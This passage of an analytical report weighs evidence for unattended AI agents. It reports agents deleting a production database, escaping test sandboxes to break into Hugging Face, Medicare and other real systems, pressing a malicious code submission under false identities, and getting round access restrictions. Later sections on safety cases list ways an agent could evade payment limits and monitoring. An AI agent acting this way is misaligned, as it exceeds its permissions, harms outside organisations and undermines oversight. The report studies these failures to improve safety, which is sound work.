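Crane also publishes the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, written when he asked for an explanation. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true, and Replit's agent had been wrong about something as simple as whether the data was recoverable. One rule in the confession covers only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so read literally it didn't apply to a storage volume at a hosting company.

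Early records can exaggerate the damage too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI-generated summary, dated three days after the deletion, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's account, the 30 hours were the time he had spent waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, and the missing data was later recovered.

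### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real outside systems.

OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, its models escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the sandbox had been "tested and validated", but that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. A sandbox test therefore covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of, and a more capable agent may find others.

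OpenAI also relied on a repair that it had not fully tested. In late May, staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, the security team closed one known route, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume, without understanding how far the agents had got. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The company calculates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

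METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). What the public knows about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests run with an outside firm, Irregular. The models were instructed that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows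 of real data. In another, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems.

This limit had never existed, and trying to open an outside website from the test machine could have revealed that. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic's report gives the total number of runs reviewed, which is unusual for an incident report. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 are runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and Anthropic doesn't give the number in which the connection was open. If it was open in only 1,000 runs, the rate for those runs would be six in 1,000. Four of the six runs also used the same scenario, so they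 are closer to one failure repeated four times than to four separate failures.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal model, stopped on its own. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions because each model faced a different scenario.

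The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had deliberately left the internet connection open. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

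Here the untested limit was the models' own behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision soon enough. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

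AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, so readers can calculate rates for this test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7% by the rule of three. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is greater because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

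### From tests to ordinary products

These rates don't carry over to a product that a shop might buy, because the testers had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. Many of the tasks were also extremely hard. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while getting around the restrictions. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

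OpenAI later found that its usual safeguards, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. The published figure is only a ratio, so the remaining rate depends on the original one. A hundredfold reduction would leave 2,000 cases in a million runs if the original rate were 20%, but only one in a million if it were one in 10,000. Anthropic also says that its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its tests.

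In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal denied the agent access to some information and the agent found a way around the restriction. It obtained some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

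The failed limit was the portal's own access control, on a dated system the government has since decided to replace. The case weakens the objection that agents attack outside systems only when testers ask them to attack something. It doesn't establish how customers' agents behave, because this agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The evidence that agents in ordinary products break into outside systems is weaker. The Turkish news agency Anadolu mentions an Australian man whose agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a Pilates class, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. If the report is accurate, this has happened outside laboratories, but it is a single second-hand account.

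### How the Medicare breach came to light

The Medicare case also shows how easily a failure can go unrecorded. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. On 10 September, it emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the message the next day, about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline.

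At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions into their systems either.

Official descriptions of the case have also changed. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI agents' contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. According to the November reconstruction, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three sites Marles had described, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare,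 before it turned to Medicare.

The Medicare portal case has received attention out of proportion to its known damage. It led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and gave the government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists it alongside earlier Australian data breaches, including one at the insurer Medibank that exposed the personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million people. The interest is understandable, since this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but press coverage is a very poor guide to which breaches did the most harm.

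### Publicity or a pattern?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu in August 2026 that people shouldn't treat every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He thinks the agents are pursuing the goals they were given in ways their operators didn't intend, which is very different from being impossible to control. He also distrusts the companies' accounts, because dramatic stories about powerful models attract investors and may influence regulation in the companies' favour.

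Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, finds the incidents increasingly hard to dismiss as publicity. He told Anadolu that some people had suspected the Hugging Face case was a marketing stunt, but similar behaviour then appeared in other tests. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Schneier concludes from the instructions AISI published that the agents had found loopholes in the rules more than they had broken them.

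Schneier is more convincing than Thickstun on whether the events happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal, and AISI has no product to sell. Thickstun's suspicion applies better to how companies describe the events. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about highly capable agents, but Anthropic's models used basic techniques, and Kwon told the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated".

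Schneier's claim that "it's happening everywhere" goes further than the record. The cases overlap, since Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's disclosure and AISI's. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models breached another company's systems, but that happened in a test by Irregular, which was also involved in Anthropic's incidents, so the Meta and Anthropic cases may share a cause. After the first two disclosures, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that they did not establish an industry pattern but did make the risk more than hypothetical. The later cases make it harder to blame a single developer. They also came to light partly because companies had begun to search old records. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure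 in July.

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That would help explain why incidents happen, but estimating how often they happen also requires knowing how many runs there were. OpenAI is already using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. If it also published how many runs it had searched, broken down by task type and safeguards, and how often the search missed known cases, outsiders could begin to estimate how often its agents cause such incidents.

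## Driverless cars and autonomous medical software

In the United States, companies must report driverless car crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes its mileage, which lets the public compare its crashes with the distance its cars have driven. In medicine, regulators have let one program interpret images of the eye without a doctor looking at them, and Utah is testing whether another can renew prescriptions. These systems do much narrower jobs than most AI agents, but they are among the few for which this kind of evidence exists.

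### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from RAND's study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

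One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human death rate also changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would make the requirement 224 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's estimates reach hundreds of billions of miles for more demanding comparisons.

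Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles when the report appeared, and that even 10 million would be too few to support statistical conclusions about safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before their public release.

Less severe crashes are easier to study because they happen more often. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, and 3.77 that cause any injury. Testing a driverless car against those rates would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury or fatal crash, or 800,000 miles without any injury crash.

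### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures with the human rate taken as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

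| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even with so few crashes, chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large.

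Waymo's cars did best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against a predicted 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against a predicted 169). Other drivers may have caused many of those by running into a Waymo, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind these comparisons. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's summary of it reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures for 271.3 million miles use the same methods but are newer than either paper, so no journal has reviewed them.

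Outsiders can check much of this work. Waymo takes its crash counts from its reports to NHTSA and publishes a list of the crashes it counted, so researchers can recalculate the rates, although the mileage still comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't use mileage and instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

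### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers varies widely by city, mostly because the human crash rate does. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close (0.67 and 0.86), so its reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

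People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to NHTSA. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% it assumes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

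The comparison also has to use the same unit on both sides. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo hits another car, only the Waymo is added to the company's record, so the matching human figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 would understate the human crash rate by over 40%.

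Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of replacing average human drivers with its cars, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

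A taxi company would want to know how driverless cars compare with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) tried to compare them in San Francisco, using crash and mileage data for Uber drivers. The driverless data covered only about a million miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise, too few for firm conclusions about serious crashes. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, so Waymo's record is poor evidence about driverless cars in general.

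### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a count of fatal crashes or a comparison of death rates. It says it hasn't driven far enough in its cities for such a comparison to be statistically significant. Its serious category includes deaths, so at most about three of those crashes can have been fatal. The number could be higher, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time.

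Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above RAND's baseline of 1.09. One death would raise the bound to about 1.75. RAND's baseline is also a poor match for Waymo's cars, since it covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads.

The fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but a car could avoid common accidents and still have a rare fault that kills people. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which Waymo ran itself.

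### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims for damage and injury that other people made against the insurers of Waymo cars and of human-driven cars from similar postcodes. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims for the Waymo cars.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so its newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

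Liability claims depend partly on who was responsible for a crash, while Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of responsibility, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. They are not fully independent, because Gode, Chen and Victor, three of the six people who wrote the first insurance study, also co-wrote Waymo's first crash paper. Waymo still describes the second insurance study as under peer review.

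### Remote assistance and limits on where the cars drive

A Waymo car can request more information from a person at a remote centre when it meets a situation it can't interpret. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. Nobody approves the ordinary driving between requests, much as a refund agent handles routine cases itself and passes hard ones to a clerk.

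Waymo's crash rates measure the combined performance of its cars and the remote staff who respond to their requests for help. The company's safety figures don't include how often the cars request help or what would have happened without a response. To estimate how the cars would perform alone, outsiders would need at least the number of requests per million miles and the share of requests in which the car's planned action was wrong.

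The record also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Its current cities get hardly any snow, so good results in Phoenix are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Chicago blizzard. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

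Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, since splitting them would leave too few for each. More than 90 million of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the record is weighted towards recent versions. But the record can't show that a new update is safe, so Waymo relies on tests before release and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

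### Tesla and supervised driving

In the federal crash data, Tesla's cars appear mainly under Level 2 on the SAE scale of driving automation. At this level, the car can steer and control its speed, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports, and attributes this mainly to the size of its fleet. Without mileage, the number of reports can't show whether Tesla's system is more or less dangerous than others.

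Even a low crash rate per mile would measure the system and the driver together. If a Tesla covers 10,000 miles without a crash, the software may have driven perfectly, or the driver may have grabbed the wheel five times to prevent an accident. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that autonomous cars tested in San Francisco with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. That result is weak evidence of how the same cars would perform without the safety driver.

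Miles driven under supervision can't show how safe a car is without it. Evidence that Tesla can safely run a taxi service without drivers would have to come from miles its cars drove with no one ready to intervene, and a fair comparison would use human crash rates from the same streets. Records of how often supervising drivers took over, and why, could help Tesla decide when to begin such a service.

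### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment can prevent much of this, but many patients never see an eye specialist. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine.

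"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no doctor reviews the images at the clinic, but that the software selects patients for referral and doesn't make a final diagnosis. A specialist therefore examines the patients it flags, while patients it clears may go home without anyone looking at their images. The manufacturer accepts legal liability for the software's performance, which is unusual in medicine.

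The FDA based its decision on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, where the product would be used, and excluded anyone with a history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff took the photographs after standardised training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to set the standard for judging the software.

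Abràmoff and colleagues set their success thresholds in advance. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity).

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

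Sensitivity and specificity both passed, but the evidence for specificity is stronger because its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the software would have failed on sensitivity under the stricter rule in Chatrath and colleagues' READY procedure, which requires the lower confidence bound to reach the target.

In the trial, 198 people had more than mild disease, and the software missed about 25 of them. In a similar group, about one in 24 patients with a negative result would have the disease. That error rate may be acceptable for screening, especially if patients would otherwise not be examined, but it is far higher than one failure in 1,000.

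Some of the 900 participants are missing from the results. Abràmoff and colleagues give the 198 as 23.8% of participants, which implies a total of about 832, nearly 70 fewer than 900. The software also couldn't produce a result for about 4% of patients because their images weren't good enough. A clinic needs another way to examine those patients, whose eyes may be less healthy than average.

In a separate Dutch study, IDx-DR's results varied with the definition of a correct answer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review article, reports that three retinal specialists graded the images under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR detected 91% of the patients who needed referral under one set and 68% under the other. It also identified only 62% to 64% of vision-threatening cases as vision-threatening, though it may still have referred some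 of the others for milder disease.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The state suspended certain licensing rules for 12 months so that Doctronic's AI could renew existing prescriptions. The software confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the medicine label and checks a prescription database. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew controlled substances.

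Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, describes a programme without physician involvement, although doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, has a weaker requirement that doctors check the first 250 patients overall. The table shows what each phase could demonstrate if every reviewed decision were right and the cases were independent.

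| Phase | Doctors' review | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | 3% for every 100 cases in the sample |

It matters a great deal whether the 250 patients are counted overall or per drug class. The approved list covers at least nine classes, including heart medicines, antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly across nine classes, each would have about 28 patients, and finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate for any one class at about 10%. A mistake with a blood thinner can also do far more harm than a mistake with vitamin D.

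The pilot's early results were imperfect. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered about a third of those referrals overcautious.

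In every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that a doctor wasn't ready to approve. These weren't necessarily harmful errors. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor still had to approve each renewal, so the absence of incidents is not evidence that the AI could work without doctors.

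The 91% is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state had begun an independent review. Even with a full 250 patients, the 95% interval for the rate at which doctors disagreed with recommended renewals would be roughly 5% to 14%. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could both approve the wrong drug and count as agreeing. In May, the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

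Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a much higher figure, from a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. But renewing a long-term prescription is a different task from treating an urgent complaint, and the company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The lower figure from the pilot is more relevant because it comes from the task the AI would do alone.

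The Utah agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often its AI agrees with doctors, but unlike the IDx-DR trial, it sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. The published results also don't show how often two doctors reviewing the same requests would disagree. If that rate is 9%, the AI may already be about as good as a doctor, but if it is 2%, the AI isn't.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was approving every renewal. That is a good defence of phase one, but it doesn't apply to phase two, when doctors review a renewal only after the AI has issued it, though a pharmacist can still question the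 prescription. The department said that phase two would begin only once phase one had demonstrated consistent safety.

By October 2026, Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's results can't show whether those companies' products are safe. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of a related risk, that a company may change its own product substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

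### What general-purpose agents lack

Waymo's cars do the same job every mile, so their 271 million miles can be treated as one record. IDx-DR performs one test on one kind of image. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then edit a contract, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Customers also give their agents different tools and instructions, which makes it hard to combine their records.

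Harm on the road is comparatively easy to count because it is clear whether an airbag deployed, and police and insurers keep their own records of the worst crashes. When an agent misreads a contract, there is no such clear signal. Somebody has to look for the mistake, perhaps months later, and reviewers may disagree about whether it was one.

Police records and mileage estimates had also established a baseline for human drivers before Waymo's cars existed. Few offices know how often their employees pay the wrong invoice or misfile a document, so a company that measures an agent's error rate at 2% may not know whether that is better or worse than its employees' rate. Utah's pilot also lacks a human baseline, even though doctors have been renewing prescriptions for generations.

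NHTSA requires companies to report driverless crashes, and Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic. A company whose agent sends a customer the wrong refund usually doesn't have to disclose it. But requiring companies to report every trivial mistake by every agent would create an enormous amount of paperwork.

Some agents could have all four of these advantages. For example, the refund shop could restrict its agent to one kind of request, have auditors count wrong payments, measure its clerks on the same cases, and require its vendor to report failures. To get the same evidence for a general-purpose assistant, a company would have to divide the assistant's work into tasks and test each one, and the results would not cover new tasks that employees give it later.

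## Combining the evidence into a case for unattended operation

A shop that restricts its refund agent to one kind of request, tests its payment limits and audits its decisions will collect several kinds of evidence. Somebody then has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies letting the agent run alone. Engineers in other industries make such decisions using safety cases, such as Waymo's. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

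### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the refund agent cannot pay out more than $10,000 in a day". The evidence might be a log of 500 failed attempts to push the payment system past that limit. The argument is that the log supports the claim because every payment goes through the tested system and the 500 attempts covered the ways the limit could plausibly fail. A critic can challenge each step separately. If the agent can also send money through a second payment provider, the claim is false even though the log is accurate.

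*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. British regulators have also required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators have to argue that their own installation is safe, as well as follow general rules. This approach suits new technology because few good rules exist for it.

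The closest standard for machines that run without people is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It covers autonomous products, mainly driverless cars. The manufacturer has to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics and keep it up to date after release. But UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so a buyer still has to find out what level of risk the manufacturer accepted.

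AI developers have begun to adopt the method. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for its models and says that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would end in an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the foundations of such cases and defines them as arguments about deployment in a given context. The context matters to the refund shop because *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers companies that develop advanced models, not those that build products on them. Even an excellent case that a developer's model won't help anyone make a weapon would not cover refunds.

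### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

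The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting its tests and track whether it recognises that someone is testing it. They should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep records that an agent can't alter. Monitoring software should alert a person on call and pause the run before harm occurs.

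According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the documentation and that any one of them be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

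The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to training, not to OpenAI's internal use of its models or their release to customers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews for those stages too. A model has to pass one before it moves from sandboxed research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews cover the model and OpenAI's safeguards, so they can't establish whether a particular shop has configured its payment limits correctly.

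The shop could still copy the automatic pause. If an alert about unusual refunds went out at three in the morning and nobody responded within 15 minutes, the agent would stop issuing refunds until somebody did, and a few customers would have to wait until morning for their money.

### A case for bounded autonomy

If the shop limits its agent to $50 per refund and 200 refunds a day, direct payouts can't exceed $10,000 a day, however badly the agent behaves. The total loss also depends on how soon someone notices. An agent that approves every request could cost the shop $70,000 in a week, or $140,000 if the first audit comes after two weeks. A complete case therefore needs a claim about how quickly the shop would detect a problem and stop the agent.

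The main evidence would come from people trying to break the limits, using the agent's own login. They would need to answer questions such as these:

- Does the $50 limit apply to each refund or to each order? If it applies to each refund, the agent could repay a $400 order in eight parts.
- When does the count restart? If it restarts at midnight, the agent could pay out $20,000 within a few minutes, half of it just before midnight and half just after.
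- What happens when two copies of the agent run at once? Each may have its own count of 200.
- If the counter breaks, does the payment system stop paying, or does it carry on without counting?
- Can the agent change the limit, or find a login that can? The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key from an unrelated file.

A single payment of $51 disproves the claim, so the testers should try the worst cases they can devise instead of running thousands of typical requests.

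A working payment system rejects a $51 payment whichever AI model requests it, but the model matters if the agent might find a way around the limit. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research sandboxes. A test with a weaker model could miss a route that a stronger one would find, so the shop should repeat its tests for ways around the limit when it upgrades the agent.

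The limits also apply only to refunds. An agent that wrongly refuses 200 claims of $50 each in a day costs customers $10,000 without paying out anything. It might also reveal someone's address, issue store credit or promise a replacement the shop doesn't have. For each of these harms, the shop has to remove the agent's ability to cause it, set another limit or decide that the harm is acceptable. It can remove some abilities easily, for example by letting the agent open only the order a customer is asking about. Wrong refusals are harder to limit, although letting customers appeal to a clerk would help. If the shop can't limit the other harms, it should claim only that payouts are limited.

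### A case for reliability

The second case needs a different claim, for example that fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's decisions are wrong. By the rule of three, about 3,000 correct decisions in a row would support it with 95% confidence, provided the decisions are independent and represent the agent's normal work. Someone with no stake in the result also has to check each decision, preferably by making their own before seeing the agent's.

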